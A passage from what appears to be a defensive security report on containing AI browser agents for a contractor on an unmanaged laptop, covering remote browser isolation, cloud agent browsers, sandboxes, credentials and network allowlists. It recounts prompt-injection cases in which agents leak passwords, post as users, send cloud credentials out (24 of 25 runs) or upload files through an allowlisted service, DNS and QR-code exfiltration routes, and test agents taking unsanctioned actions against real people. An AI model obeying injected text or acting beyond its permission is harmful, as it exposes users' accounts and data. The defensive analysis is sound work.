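UCM's test was small. It used the 12 attacker goals from WASP, the benchmark that ceLLMate also used on GitLab. The original attacks no longer worked against recent models, so Nikolić and colleagues strengthened them, for instance by giving the agent a task that required it to read the malicious text. Even then, only about two of the 12 attacks succeeded against an undefended Claude Sonnet 4. The case for UCM therefore rests more on the argument that a typed answer can't carry an instruction than on the drop in attack success from 17% to zero.

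Villa and colleagues tested Prismata in the WebArena test environment against three kinds of malicious pop-up modelled on advertisements. Without Prismata, the agent interacted with the pop-ups in 63.9% to 100% of runs. With Prismata, one kind still worked in 2.1% of runs and the other two never did. Prismata can simply remove pop-ups because few tasks need them. An instruction hidden in an email that the agent has to read would be a harder test. They also tried an attack from WASP that changes the user's email address, but it succeeded only once in 21 attempts without any defence, so Prismata had little room to improve on that result.

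INTACT's test used the most realistic pages, 1,091 landing pages captured from the live web with their advertisements and other outside content. Iqbal told the model to follow any instruction it found, even against the user's wishes. In 132 of the 140 attacks that got past INTACT's planner, the planner proposed clicking the attacker's own element, most often a "Continue" button that looked like the next step of a form. The harness held the click for the user's consent. The test examined the agent's plans without carrying them out, and it did not measure how many users would have clicked "Allow".

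Two of the projects also measured labelling errors. When Nikolić and colleagues deliberately marked one malicious issue description as trusted, attacks on UCM succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 8% for a defence that only warned the model. With only 12 attacks, that difference could easily be chance. Villa and colleagues had an expert label 20 pages by hand, which took about an hour per page, and compared the results with those of six models. With the most cautious model's labels, the expert would have withheld about one in 76 of the elements left available to the agent. That average doesn't show whether those elements were harmless or ones an attacker would need.

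## Running the browser on another machine for people on unmanaged devices

Designs that label or hide page content rely on the browser and the program around the agent to enforce the labels. When these run on the contractor's own laptop, the client company can't tell whether they have been patched or whether malware has altered them. The company can instead run the browser on a server it controls or rents, and let the contractor use it from the laptop. This is called remote browser isolation, and how much it limits an agent depends on where the agent runs.

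### How a remote browser handles a page

CrowdStrike's *What Is Remote Browser Isolation (RBI)?* sets out the usual sequence:

1. The user requests a page, and a browser on the server fetches it.
2. The page's code runs on the server.
3. The server sends a rendering of the page to the user's device.
4. The user's clicks and keystrokes go back to the server, which passes them to the page.

Products differ mainly in what they send to the device:

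- **Pixels.** The server sends a live video of the page, so none of the page's own code or markup reaches the laptop.
- **Drawing commands.** The server sends instructions for drawing the page, and the laptop's browser carries them out. Cloudflare, a company that runs internet infrastructure, uses this method. Cloudflare's *Canvas Remoting* explains that it also covers applications that draw their own content, such as Google Sheets, but not 3D graphics.
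- **A rebuilt page.** The server removes scripts and other active content, then sends a cleaned copy. The laptop receives real page elements, so the user can select text and fill in forms much as usual.

Vendors disagree about how safe a rebuilt page is. Menlo Security, which sells such a service, claims in *The mobile isolation era begins* that no active content from the page reaches the device. Vade, which sells a competing service, claims that no vendor can remove every vulnerability from a page, so users remain at some risk. Vade's argument helps sell its own product, but it seems reasonable because the laptop's browser still has to process elements from an attacker's page, whereas it only has to display a video when the service sends pixels.

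All three methods deliver any prompt injection along with the rest of the page's text, because the injection contains no code for the server to remove. Sending pixels is slightly safer because it leaves out hidden text, which some agents read when they have access to the page itself. But an attacker can put the same injection in an ordinary visible comment.

The security company Mandiant found that attackers can use QR codes to send instructions to malware through remote browser isolation. Techzine's *QR codes bypass browser isolation for malicious C2 communication* describes this method of command and control (C2). It works because a QR code remains readable after the server has turned the page into pixels. Remote isolation can therefore keep a web page from infecting a laptop, but it may not cut off malware that is already there. Independent researchers seem to have published little else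 on how well commercial isolation services withstand attacks.

### Controls on copying, files, typing and printing

Everything the user sees or types passes between the laptop and the server, so the company can restrict it. The table shows the settings in Cloudflare's *Isolation policies* and the gaps that Cloudflare documents.

| Control | What the company can block | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
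| Copy and paste | Moving content between an isolated site and the laptop's clipboard | Copying between isolated sites, if the company allows it |
| Download | Saving files to the laptop | Files can still download into the remote browser |
| Upload | Sending files from the laptop to an isolated site | Files from online storage, or files already in the remote browser |
| Keyboard | Typing into an isolated site | Mouse clicks, including on a keyboard displayed by the page |
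| Print | Printing to the laptop's printer | No gap documented |

Cloudflare allows all of these actions by default, so a company that only turns on isolation still lets contractors download the accounts. Cloudflare can also log copying, pasting, file transfers and printing.

For the contractor's task, the company would probably block downloads and printing but allow typing, since the contractor may need it to record matches. The company could allow copying only within the remote browser. The contractor could then copy an invoice number from isolated webmail into the finance application without the number reaching the laptop's clipboard. But this setting doesn't distinguish between isolated sites, so if the remote browser can also open an attacker's site, the contractor can paste the company's accounts there.

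These controls were designed around a person at a keyboard, and even a person can get past them by photographing the screen.

### How device checks send people to the remote browser

A company usually doesn't want to isolate everyone. Cloudflare's *Isolate Access applications* gives an example that fits the contractor closely. When someone logs in to a company application, Cloudflare applies two rules in order:

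1. If the person has an employee's email address and the device's serial number is on the company's list, the application opens normally.
2. If the person has an employee's or contractor's email address but did not meet the first rule, the application opens in a remote browser.

An employee on a personal laptop therefore gets the same isolated session as the contractor. The company can add restrictions for unlisted devices, such as blocking all downloads or only those that contain credit card numbers. The contractor doesn't need to install anything.

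The serial number identifies the laptop but doesn't show whether an agent is running on it. An employee with an agent extension on a company laptop would meet the first rule and open the finance application outside the remote browser. Cloudflare also warns that a remote browser opened without Cloudflare's device software returns no results for device checks, because it isn't a company machine. A firewall rule that requires a passed check could then lock the contractor out.

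Users also have to sign in through the remote browser. Cloudflare does not send it cookies from the user's ordinary browser, so a company that isolates an application may also need to isolate its login service. Netskope's *Extended RBI Best Practices and Considertions* gives similar advice for Netskope's own service, but says the service doesn't support corporate login services such as Okta and Ping. If the finance application uses single sign-on, the sign-on cookie will be in the remote browser, where an agent may be able to use it to open other company applications.

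Netskope's remote browser discards its state at the end of each session. To avoid repeated logins, Netskope can store cookies from isolated sites in the user's own browser, under names that end in "-NS-RBI". The Private Navigation setting prevents this. Turning it on seems safer for an unmanaged laptop, since otherwise login data ends up on a device that the company can't inspect.

Isolation also covers only web pages. When a program requests data in another form, Netskope can't turn the response into an isolated page, so it fetches the data and passes it to its ordinary filters. If the contractor has an agent program with a key to the finance application's API, that program's requests could return the invoices themselves instead of a picture of them. Netskope recommends separate policies for such requests, and the company could also refuse to issue keys to contractors.

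### Enterprise browsers, extensions and cloud desktops

A company can apply similar controls without a remote browser. An enterprise browser is a separate browser, usually based on Chromium, with the company's rules built in. *Browser Security Posture Analysis* (2025) notes that using one requires the organisation to adopt an entirely new browser. A security extension adds rules to a browser the user already has. Cato Networks, which sells both, documents controls that block copying, downloads and printing and watermark the page, without managing the device. A cloud desktop runs the whole desktop, including files and other programs, on a server and shows the user a picture of it.

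| Option | Where page code runs | What reaches the laptop | Main weakness when an agent is involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote browser | Server | Pixels, drawing commands or a cleaned page | An agent on the laptop can read what the user sees |
| Enterprise browser | Laptop | The page and its data | A separate program on the laptop may read the screen |
| Security extension | Laptop | The page and its data | Another extension in the same browser may read the page |
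| Cloud desktop | Server | A picture of the desktop | An agent inside may also reach files and other programs |

Enterprise browsers and extensions depend more on the laptop being free of malware than remote browsers and cloud desktops do. *BYOD Guidance*, older UK government advice, recommended displaying information on personal devices instead of storing it there, and warned that malware can circumvent encryption and container products. An enterprise browser must process the invoices on the laptop to display them. With a remote browser or cloud desktop, malware has less to steal, though it may still record the screen and keystrokes.

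The advantage of an enterprise browser is that the company can usually decide which extensions and agents may run in it. This would keep the contractor's own agent extension away from the finance application if the application could not be opened in other browsers.

CrowdStrike calls remote isolation a legacy technology and promotes enterprise browsers and extensions, one of which it sells, as replacements. It concedes that browsers with added security features don't isolate as strongly as a remote browser.

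Microsoft reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *How to have secure remote working with a BYOD policy* (2020). It compared three ways to let staff use their own devices and rated a cloud desktop as the lowest risk, ahead of browser access with session controls. Microsoft sells cloud desktops, and the comparison was about people working from home. If the contractor's agent ran inside a cloud desktop, an attacker could send it a malicious email to try to use the desktop's files and programs as well as the accounts in its browser, so a remote browser would expose less.

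The UK's NCSC has also warned that some work should never be done on personal devices. One of its researchers told organisations to revoke administrators' access from them immediately, however well they had configured everything else. The contractor's work may be suitable for a personal laptop, but the company should not let anyone administer the finance application from it.

### When the agent runs inside the remote browser

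*Securing Web Browsers and Defending Against Malvertising for Non-Federal Organizations* (2023), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes browser isolation as a logical barrier between the browser and the rest of the system. That barrier does not separate an agent inside the remote browser from the signed-in accounts.

If a page exploits a browser bug, its code runs on the remote machine, away from the contractor's files. The attacker may still be able to use the accounts signed in to the remote browser, so the company has to keep that browser patched.

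Running the browser on another machine does little against prompt injection. Cloudflare's copy and download controls apply when data moves between the server and the laptop, but an agent following injected instructions can read an invoice in one remote tab and type it into another without using the clipboard or moving the data to the laptop.

Shapira and colleagues tested how much an agent's location matters. They built City-Explorer, a mock travel site with visitor comments, and posted comments containing malicious instructions as text or images. They then asked four agents to do ordinary tasks, such as summarising a page. The instructions resembled helpful notes about the task, such as a notice that the page was out of date and a newer version was available elsewhere.

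| Agent | Where it ran | What the researchers got it to do |
|---|---|---|
| Do Browser | Extension in the user's browser | Join a video call with the camera on, reveal a saved Facebook password and send it to the attacker, and post a false confession on Twitter |
| Browser Use | Clean browser on the user's computer | Read a local system file and send it to the attacker |
| OpenOperator | Remote browser that kept nothing between sessions | Reload a page repeatedly until the agent crashed |
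| OpenAI Operator | Remote browser that could keep logins | Post an embarrassing comment as the user, open another website and return a false summary |

Running the agent remotely prevented attacks on the user's camera and local files, but Operator could still act through the account it was signed in to. The researchers also classify remote agents with saved logins as vulnerable to theft of private data. They didn't demonstrate such a theft on Operator, but the attack that made Operator reveal a user's private email address on Hacker News shows that it was possible.

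The user had told Operator to handle the task "end-to-end" while they were away. Without that phrase, the researchers found it much harder to make Operator post the comment without asking for confirmation. The tests also used products and models from 2025, and newer models resist prompt injection better. The differences that come from where the agents run should last longer than the success rates, because changing the model doesn't give a server access to the contractor's camera.

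Better resistance to malicious instructions may not be enough for an agent with many accounts. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that even a 1% failure rate is unacceptable when an agent can use financial or communication services. If each malicious email had an independent 1% chance of success, an agent that read 100 of them would have about a 63% chance of following the instructions in at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

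Running the browser on a server does let the company enforce other limits, even when someone uses it from an unmanaged laptop. Cloudflare routes isolated traffic through a gateway where the company can block particular kinds of request and search outgoing data for sensitive content. However, a search for credit card numbers would catch only the most obvious leaks and would miss an agent's summary of what each supplier charges.

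### When the agent runs on the laptop

Suppose the company puts only the finance application in a remote browser, and the contractor uses an agent extension in the laptop's ordinary browser. The application is displayed on the contractor's screen, so the agent can take a screenshot, find the "Record match" button and click it. The laptop sends the click to the server, which has no obvious way to distinguish it from a click by the contractor.

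How well a remote browser works for an agent depends on how the agent reads pages. If the browser sends a video stream, an agent that relies on page elements would find little it can use, because a button is only part of the picture. An agent that reads screenshots would not have this problem. If the browser sends a rebuilt page instead, both kinds of agent may be able to read it.

The copying controls don't stop such an agent. It can read a supplier's bank details from the screen, switch to a local tab and type them into an attacker's form. This uses neither the clipboard nor a file, so Cloudflare has no copy or download to block or log. Even without an attacker, the agent may send screenshots of the finance application to the company that runs its model, which could break the client company's rules on who may handle its data.

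Disabling the keyboard would keep the agent from typing into the finance application, but not from reading it or clicking. The agent could also still type into the attacker's form in the local browser. A watermark such as Cato's might help trace a leaked screenshot, but data the agent typed out wouldn't carry it.

Remote isolation may even weaken origin-based limits on the laptop. In one of Cloudflare's arrangements, the user opens an isolated application by adding its address to the end of the company's Cloudflare address. Every application opened this way has the same origin in the laptop's browser. A defence such as SOPGuard, which requests approval when data moves between origins, might therefore not detect an agent copying data from the finance application to payroll.

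The company has few ways to keep an agent off a laptop it doesn't manage. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *End user device security for Bring-Your-Own-Device (BYOD) deployment models* lists unauthorised applications among the main risks of personal devices, because they may gain access to files, other applications and data. The company can forbid agents in the contractor's contract, but it would have trouble detecting whether the contractor used one. Providing an approved agent inside the remote browser might work better, because the contractor would have less reason to use another.

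### The contractor's task in four arrangements

The table compares where the agent runs and which accounts it can use. As before, the flow counts include the signed-in sites and the supplier's portal, but not other sites the agent can open.

| Arrangement | What a captured agent can reach | Cross-site flows |
|---|---|---|
| Agent on the laptop, finance application in a remote browser | All 12 accounts and the laptop files its permissions allow | 156 |
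| Agent in a remote browser with all 12 accounts | All 12 accounts | 156 |
| Agent in a remote browser with webmail and the finance application | Those two accounts | 6 |
| Agent in a remote browser with the finance application only | That account and any invoices the contractor uploads | 2 |

Isolating only the finance application leaves all 156 flows in place because the agent can still read the remote page and type into it. This isolation keeps downloaded reports off the laptop, which may be what the company wanted, but it doesn't contain the agent. Moving the agent and all 12 accounts to the server protects the laptop's files but leaves the same 156 flows in place.

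The fall to six comes from using fewer accounts, as it did with the separate profile, which left the laptop's files exposed.

In the last arrangement, the contractor opens the emails on the laptop and uploads the invoices to the remote browser. The agent works with the finance application and the supplier's portal, so there are 2 × 1 = 2 flows. It can't email the accounts to a stranger or use the contractor's mailbox to reset passwords. An uploaded invoice can still contain a prompt injection, which could make the agent record a false match or send data to the portal. The agent could also type data into an attacker's site unless the company restricts which sites the remote browser can open. The main drawback is that the contractor has to collect the invoices by hand, which is part of the work the agent was supposed to do.

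### Cloud browsers built for agents

Most remote isolation products were built for people to use, but several companies now sell remote browsers that software controls directly, often with a new environment for each task.

AWS's *Interact with web applications using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser* describes a remote browser service from Amazon's cloud business. A customer's program starts a session, and the agent then sends commands to open pages, click and type. A session ends after 15 minutes by default but can last up to eight hours. A person can watch the session live and take over, for example to log in. According to AWS's *Session management*, written while the service was in preview, each session runs in its own small virtual machine, which AWS destroys afterwards.

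AgentBay, a research system, also separates each session's processes, files and network. *AgentBay* (2025) stresses that a person can take over from the agent within the same session. This is convenient when a site requires a second login factor, but the agent then gets back a browser in which the person may have just signed in.

A separate machine for each task costs more, and some systems share browsers instead. *TrEnv-X* (2025) describes a design in which several agents (ten, for example) share one browser, each with its own tabs. Its developers added no further security between the agents because they assumed none would handle sensitive data. A company shouldn't use this design for the contractor's invoices. It should ask a vendor whether "one session per agent" means a separate machine or only separate tabs.

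AWS claims that destroying the virtual machine eliminates any risk of data leaking from one session to another. Even if that is true of the machine itself, a good deal can outlast it:

- **Logins.** In February 2026, AWS added saved profiles, which store cookies and other site data so that a later session starts signed in. AWS's *Using browser profiles* warns that these may contain authentication cookies and tells customers to restrict access to them.
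- **Recordings.** If the customer turns on recording, AWS stores page changes, user actions and network traffic in the customer's own cloud storage. For the contractor's task, a recording could contain much of the data that the company was trying to keep off the laptop.
- **Session data.** The preview documentation gives a retention period of 30 days.
- **Files.** AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports managed session storage* (2026) announced a preview that keeps an agent's files after its machine stops. This is part of AWS's service for running the agent's program, which is separate from the browser.
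- **Changes on websites.** Any false match stays in the finance application.

Saved files can carry an attack into the next session just as an agent's memory can, even though the new virtual machine is clean.

A saved profile could also carry an attack into later sessions. In one of Trail of Bits' tests, a malicious page got the agent to log in to the attacker's account. If the customer's program saved the profile after such an attack, the next session would start in that account. AWS saves a profile only on request, and each save overwrites the last. A customer can therefore avoid this by logging in, saving the profile before the agent reads any untrusted page, and never saving it after a task. Someone will have to log in again when the cookies expire.

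Some vendors claim that their cloud browsers also prevent prompt injection. Help Net Security's *Menlo Security delivers unified governance and threat prevention for AI agents* repeats Menlo's claim, from March 2026, that its product separates instructions from data so that agents never mistake one for the other, but the article includes no test results. The claim conflicts with the NCSC's argument that language models have no such separation, unless Menlo keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions. A company considering the product should ask Menlo whether it does this, and ask for results from tests against an attacker who knows how the product works.

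If the client company rents the cloud browser, it can choose the accounts, set the network rules and delete the recordings. If the contractor uses a personal subscription instead, the company's data moves from the laptop to another business that the company may have no contract with. Device checks help somewhat. Under Cloudflare's example rules, the contractor's cloud browser isn't on the list of company machines, so the finance application would open inside the company's remote browser, which the agent would use through the contractor's. The company could block downloads of its invoices to the contractor's cloud browser, but the agent could still read them on the screen.

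## Restricting tools, files, computing and network access

A remote browser controls what passes between a server and a laptop, but many agents also open files, query databases and run programs outside the browser. If the client company runs an approved agent for the contractor on its own server, the company can decide which tools the agent has, which folders it can open and which network addresses it can contact.

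Suppose the company does this for the invoice task. Its mail system saves suppliers' invoices in a folder, and the agent has five tools:

- `read_invoice` opens one file in the folder.
- `get_statement` fetches a supplier's statement from the portal.
- `find_entry` searches the finance application.
- `record_match` links an invoice to an entry there.
- `run_code` runs any program the model writes, which is a quick way to compare hundreds of figures.

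### One tool call from request to result

A tool is a function that the harness offers to the model, with a name and a set of arguments. Say the model concludes that invoice 2041 matches entry 883. Its call then goes through six stages, and the company can set a different limit at each:

1. **Request.** The model writes a short piece of structured text that names `record_match` and the two numbers. The limit here is the list of tools, because the harness rejects a call to any tool that isn't on it.
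2. **Policy check.** The harness compares the call with the company's rules and then allows it, refuses it or asks the contractor.
3. **Execution.** The tool's program runs. If it starts other programs, a sandbox limits the files and processes they can use.
4. **Sign-in.** A proxy (a program that relays requests) outside the sandbox adds the agent's credential for the finance application.
5. **Network.** A proxy compares the destination with the list of permitted addresses, then forwards the request or blocks it.
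6. **Result.** The finance application's reply goes back to the harness, which can inspect it before adding it to the model's context. Any text in the reply can then influence the next call.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses a similar sequence in its testing software, Inspect. According to UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. The tool call runs in Inspect's main process, but the work it triggers, such as a shell command, can run in the sandbox, according to UK AISI's *Sandboxing*. This keeps the program that applies the rules away from code the agent wrote. UK AISI still expects that agents may one day try to attack Inspect's own code from inside the sandbox.

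The policy check in the second stage doesn't cover everything a tool does. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's security testers, points out that once a tool starts another program, the harness cannot monitor or control that program. An approved call to `run_code` could therefore do something the rules forbid. Limits set by the operating system apply to every process in the sandbox, however it started. But many products put only command-line tools in the sandbox and leave file editing, search and startup scripts outside it.

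Some tools run on another company's computers, so cutting off the sandbox's network doesn't stop them. For example, a model provider may offer a web search that runs on its own servers. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has a separate permission for such tools in its testing platform, Hawk. At Hawk's strict setting, researchers have to allow the provider's search explicitly, even if they have already allowed internet access, according to METR's *Hardening high risk evals*.

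Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes proxies that can use a small, fast model to inspect a tool's output before the agent's model receives it. Anthropic prefers this to reading the logs later, because once a malicious output has led the agent to leak data, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. The inspecting model can still miss an attack.

### Narrow tools instead of general ones

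With separate tools for searching and editing the finance application, the company can let the agent search at any time but record matches only during a task. If one tool did both, the company would have to grant both permissions or neither. Anthropic observes that companies can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can change live data.

Limiting the arguments a tool accepts restricts it further. When the agent calls `get_statement`, the model chooses a supplier from a list and the tool's code fills in the web address, so a captured agent can't add an account balance to the address. `record_match` accepts only two numbers. With 40 open invoices and 40 entries, a captured agent can propose 40 × 40 = 1,600 pairs, of which 40 are correct. The tool could also refuse any pair whose totals differ, which would rule out most of the wrong ones, but a forged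 invoice that copied a genuine total would still pass.

With the first four tools, the agent reads three sources (the folder, the portal and the finance application) and writes to one of them. That leaves 1 × (3 − 1) = 2 flows, and the task needs both. Google's Agent Origin Sets also left two flows at best, but only if the contractor opened the emails by hand.

`run_code` undoes much of this, because a program written by the model can bypass the other tools' argument checks and do anything that the sandbox's files, credentials and network permit. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* calls arbitrary code execution the highest-impact risk in an agent that an attacker can reach, and advises companies to avoid command-line tools wherever possible. The advice is based on six months of testing agents, although NVIDIA doesn't report how many it tested or how often each weakness appeared.

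Having a second model review each command offers limited protection. The reviewing model tends to approve package installations and test runs because software developers do them constantly, but both can run any code an attacker has put in the package or the test. Instructions to the first model are no more dependable. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies warn in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that agents may even bypass system-level instructions.

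The company could replace `run_code` with a tool that only compares two lists of totals. SPIDES similarly bars the agent from running its own code in a browser page. If the company needs general code, for instance because every supplier uses a different spreadsheet, it can run that code in a separate sandbox with copies of the spreadsheets but no credentials or network access.

Restricting access also means deciding who may use the agent. NVIDIA found several agents that held one person's credentials but took instructions from any authorised user on the company's internal network. If two contractors share an invoice agent, it should give each of them only the records they could open themselves.

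### Which files the agent can open

A container or virtual machine normally starts without access to the host's files. Whoever sets it up then mounts the folders the task needs, making them available inside. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, can mount a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion.

In the contractor's case, the invoice folder should be read-only, so that a captured agent can't alter an invoice to fit a false match. A second folder for results could allow writing but not deletion. The agent might still be able to overwrite earlier results, so the company would want a backup. The company has no reason to mount anything else.

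Mounting a folder does not always limit the agent to the files inside it. A shortcut in the folder may point to a file elsewhere, so the software has to find where the shortcut leads before checking whether that location is permitted.

Some files are risky to change because another program will run them later, or because they contain the agent's own settings. NVIDIA recommends blocking the agent from changing its configuration files even with the user's approval, so that a person has to edit them by hand. For other files outside the working folder, NVIDIA would allow changes with approval unless the organization has blocked that location.

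Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports that its coding agent, Claude Code, could run code from a project before the user had agreed to trust that project. The problem arose when Claude Code read the project's settings, so it now processes them only after the user agrees.

Files also build up in a sandbox as the agent works. If the company kept the same sandbox for months, a hijacked agent might find invoices from earlier suppliers or a password left there by mistake. NVIDIA suggests destroying the sandbox after each task or rebuilding it on a schedule, such as once a week.

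### Credentials kept outside the sandbox

For `record_match` to work, a program must prove to the finance application that the agent has permission. Developers often put the key for this in an environment variable, a setting that programs in the sandbox can read. NVIDIA considers this reasonable when only the company's own code runs there, but unsafe when the agent can run commands, because a hijacked agent can print the key.

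Several systems keep the key outside instead:

- In Hawk, a trusted program outside the agent's environment makes all the calls to the model. It identifies itself with a short-lived token and never holds the model provider's key, according to METR's *Sandbox network isolation*.
- In the setup that the University of Cambridge's *Docker sandboxes for agentic AI* recommends to its developers, a user can sign in to Claude from inside the sandbox, but the session token stays on the host.
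- Claude Cowork leaves the user's credentials in the computer's own password store and gives the virtual machine a limited token for each session. Revoking that token doesn't affect the user's own login.

An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why these restrictions matter. A researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine work but included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repeats of the prompt.

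Training against prompt injection helped little because the instruction came from the user, whom the model is supposed to obey. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the model's environment could have stopped the theft, either by keeping the credentials out of reach or by blocking the connection. This result comes from one prompt, and another might have failed more often, but either limit would have worked equally well whatever the wording.

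As with the 1Password broker, a captured agent can still use a credential that it can't read. Giving credentials a short lifetime mainly limits the use of stolen copies. If a token expires after 30 minutes, an attacker who obtains it can't use it the next day, but still has enough time to download the accounts unless the token's rights are also narrow.

NVIDIA's testers also obtained secrets through the agent's chat window when network limits prevented them from sending the secrets out directly. The contractor's chat likewise carries data from the company's server to an unmanaged laptop. Even if the company has blocked downloads and mounted every folder carefully, the agent can print a supplier's bank details in its answer. To prevent this, the company has to keep such details out of what the tools return.

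### What each kind of sandbox shares with its host

The rules on files and credentials work only if code can't escape the sandbox. That depends largely on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which programs go through to use files, memory and the network.

A container gives a group of processes its own files and view of the system but uses the host's kernel. gVisor adds a separate layer that behaves like a kernel and handles the container's requests first. A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, and a program called a hypervisor divides the hardware between machines. Small virtual machines, sometimes called microVMs, keep this separation but start faster because they leave out much of what an ordinary one includes.

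| Arrangement | What it shares with the host | What a flaw would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | The kernel and everything the user's account can open | An attacker needs no flaw, since a captured agent already has the user's files |
| Container | The kernel | A kernel flaw could expose the host and its other containers |
| Container with its own kernel layer | The host's kernel, but with far less direct contact | A flaw in the layer could open the way to an attack on the host's kernel |
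| Small virtual machine | The hardware and the hypervisor | A flaw in its own kernel exposes only that machine, while a hypervisor flaw could expose the host and other machines |
| Dedicated hardware | Perhaps only a network | A flaw exposes that computer and whatever it can contact |

In every row, a captured agent can use the folders and credentials that the company has supplied, without exploiting any flaw.

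Operating systems can also restrict an ordinary process, through Apple's Seatbelt on macOS or Bubblewrap on Linux. Claude Code uses both. The restricted process still shares the host's kernel, as it would in a container. NVIDIA therefore recommends full virtual machines for agents that run code. It considers gVisor better than a shared kernel but potentially weaker than a virtual machine.

Anthropic uses three of these arrangements and chooses among them partly based on who the users are. In the web chat, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code relies on the operating system's restrictions because its users are mostly developers, who can judge whether a command is dangerous. Cowork's users often can't judge this, so Anthropic gave Cowork a virtual machine with fixed boundaries.

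The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, and any failure at startup made the product unusable. Anthropic later moved the harness outside and left only code execution inside. It also moved local tool servers (separate programs that connect the agent to other software) onto the host, partly because some of them need to work with other programs there. Anthropic says moving the harness had minimal security impact, but if a product is described as running in a virtual machine, a company should still ask which of its tools run there.

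Over two years, the standard parts of these systems held, while software that Anthropic had written around them failed. This is one company's experience with its own products, but it fits what Lee and colleagues found in agentic browsers, where the page processes were separate but the agent didn't check who had sent a request. For the client company, an established virtual machine with few additions is probably safer than an elaborate system it builds itself.

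In August 2026, the UK's NCSC published interim advice that includes a four-level scale for compute isolation. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, an agent at the lowest level runs alongside other workloads without isolation, and an agent at the highest level has dedicated hardware. The NCSC warns that agents themselves might find weaknesses in a sandbox, and recommends several layers of isolation with regular checks of their configuration. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC also advises separating, where possible, the place where the agent acts, the supporting infrastructure and the service that runs the model.

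UK AISI treats isolation from the host as one of three scales, alongside limits on tools and the network. An agent can be tightly restricted on one scale and loosely on another. If the client company put the invoice agent on a separate computer but let it open any web address, a hijacked agent couldn't damage the company's other servers by breaking out of its sandbox, but it could send every invoice to a stranger.

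### Denying network connections by default

When a sandbox denies connections by default, a program inside it can connect only to the destinations on an egress allowlist. The invoice agent's allowlist might contain the finance application, the supplier's portal and, if the harness runs inside the sandbox, the service that runs the model.

In 2026, agents under test reached real systems from poorly limited environments. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* lists incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. According to the technical paper that Willison quotes in *Incident Report* (2026), UK AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of its 122 test runs, though the attempts failed. OpenAI points out that UK AISI had deliberately enabled internet access but hadn't told the agents how they could use it.

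The UK AISI incident provides little evidence about how strong sandboxes are, because the connection to the internet was open. *Cyber roundup* (2026), from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, notes that UK AISI had also disabled misuse safeguards that public versions of the models would have. It advises organisations to restrict their agents' access to the open internet.

The NCSC's second four-level scale covers network restriction, ranging from unrestricted access at the lowest level to no external access and a locally hosted model at the highest. The model has to be local because using one on a provider's servers requires an outside connection, over which the agent sends everything it reads.

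For particularly high-risk work, the NCSC recommends a disconnected environment, with tools and information downloaded in advance. The contractor's agent can't be disconnected while it works directly in an online finance application. But the company could copy the invoices and open entries into a disconnected environment, where a local model would list proposed matches for someone to check and import. An injected instruction could still corrupt the list, but the agent couldn't contact an attacker.

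Most work needs some open connections, so the company has to choose carefully which hosts to allow. Hawk, METR's software, requires each allowlist entry to name an exact host. It refuses wildcards that cover every host under a domain, which could admit hosts that nobody has checked. The company should also enforce its allowlist in a proxy that the agent can't reconfigure, and apply it to every outbound route. If it restricts the sandbox but also gives the agent a browser that opens any site, a captured agent can type the invoices into a web form.

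A proxy can hold unexpected requests, such as connections that are not on the allowlist, until a person approves them. The NCSC suggests this for cases where an allowlist gives too little control. Some proxies can also distinguish between different requests to the same application. Such a proxy could allow requests to record a match but require approval for a request to export the whole ledger.

NVIDIA suggests that companies keep a list of forbidden destinations that no user can override, let the agent connect freely to a short list of permitted ones, and require approval for anything else. The software should never reuse an approval. Otherwise, if the contractor allows one connection to a supplier's new website, a malicious invoice could get the agent to use the same permission an hour later.

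Whoever approves a request also needs to understand it. The contractor can probably tell whether a supplier's name is familiar, but may not know whether a program should contact an unfamiliar server to install a package. The company could have the proxy refuse such requests or send them to its own technical staff.

NVIDIA's testers found that well-enforced network limits made their attacks slower and less reliable. They couldn't connect to the sandbox directly, so they had to work through the agent, which sometimes began refusing their requests. NVIDIA doesn't report success rates with and without the limits, so it's hard to say how much protection they add.

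### How a permitted connection can still leak data

An allowlist can still let data leak if an attacker has an account with a permitted service. Anthropic documented such a leak in Cowork after an outside report. The allowlist permitted connections to Anthropic's own service because Cowork needs them. A malicious file in the user's folder led Claude to upload other files from that folder to an attacker's account on that service. The proxy let the files through because their destination was on the list.

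Anthropic concluded that putting a domain on an allowlist gives the agent access to every function available there. It added a proxy that forwards requests to its service only if they carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so requests using an attacker's account are blocked. This fix covers only Anthropic's service, so a company that allows other services has to check which functions each one gives the agent.

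The table does so for destinations that the invoice agent might need.

| Permitted destination | What could go wrong | A narrower rule |
|---|---|---|
| Finance application | The agent exports the ledger or writes in comments that suppliers can read | Allow only the requests that the company's tools make |
| Model provider | Files end up in another customer's account | Accept only the agent's own token |
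| Supplier's portal | The web address itself contains private data | Let the tool supply the address |
| Package repository | A malicious package enters the sandbox | Install checked packages in advance and close the connection |
| Name-lookup service | The name in a request contains private data | Look up only names on the allowlist |
| Logging service | Records go to another customer's account | Have a program outside the sandbox send the logs |

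The name lookups that Trail of Bits used to get data out of agentic browsers are easy to overlook because they happen before the connection that the allowlist controls. To find a host's numerical address, a computer may send the host's name, including any data hidden in it, to a server run by the domain's owner. NVIDIA recommends that sandboxes use only designated, trusted lookup services. Data can still leak if the trusted service forwards every lookup, so it should also refuse names the agent isn't allowed to contact.

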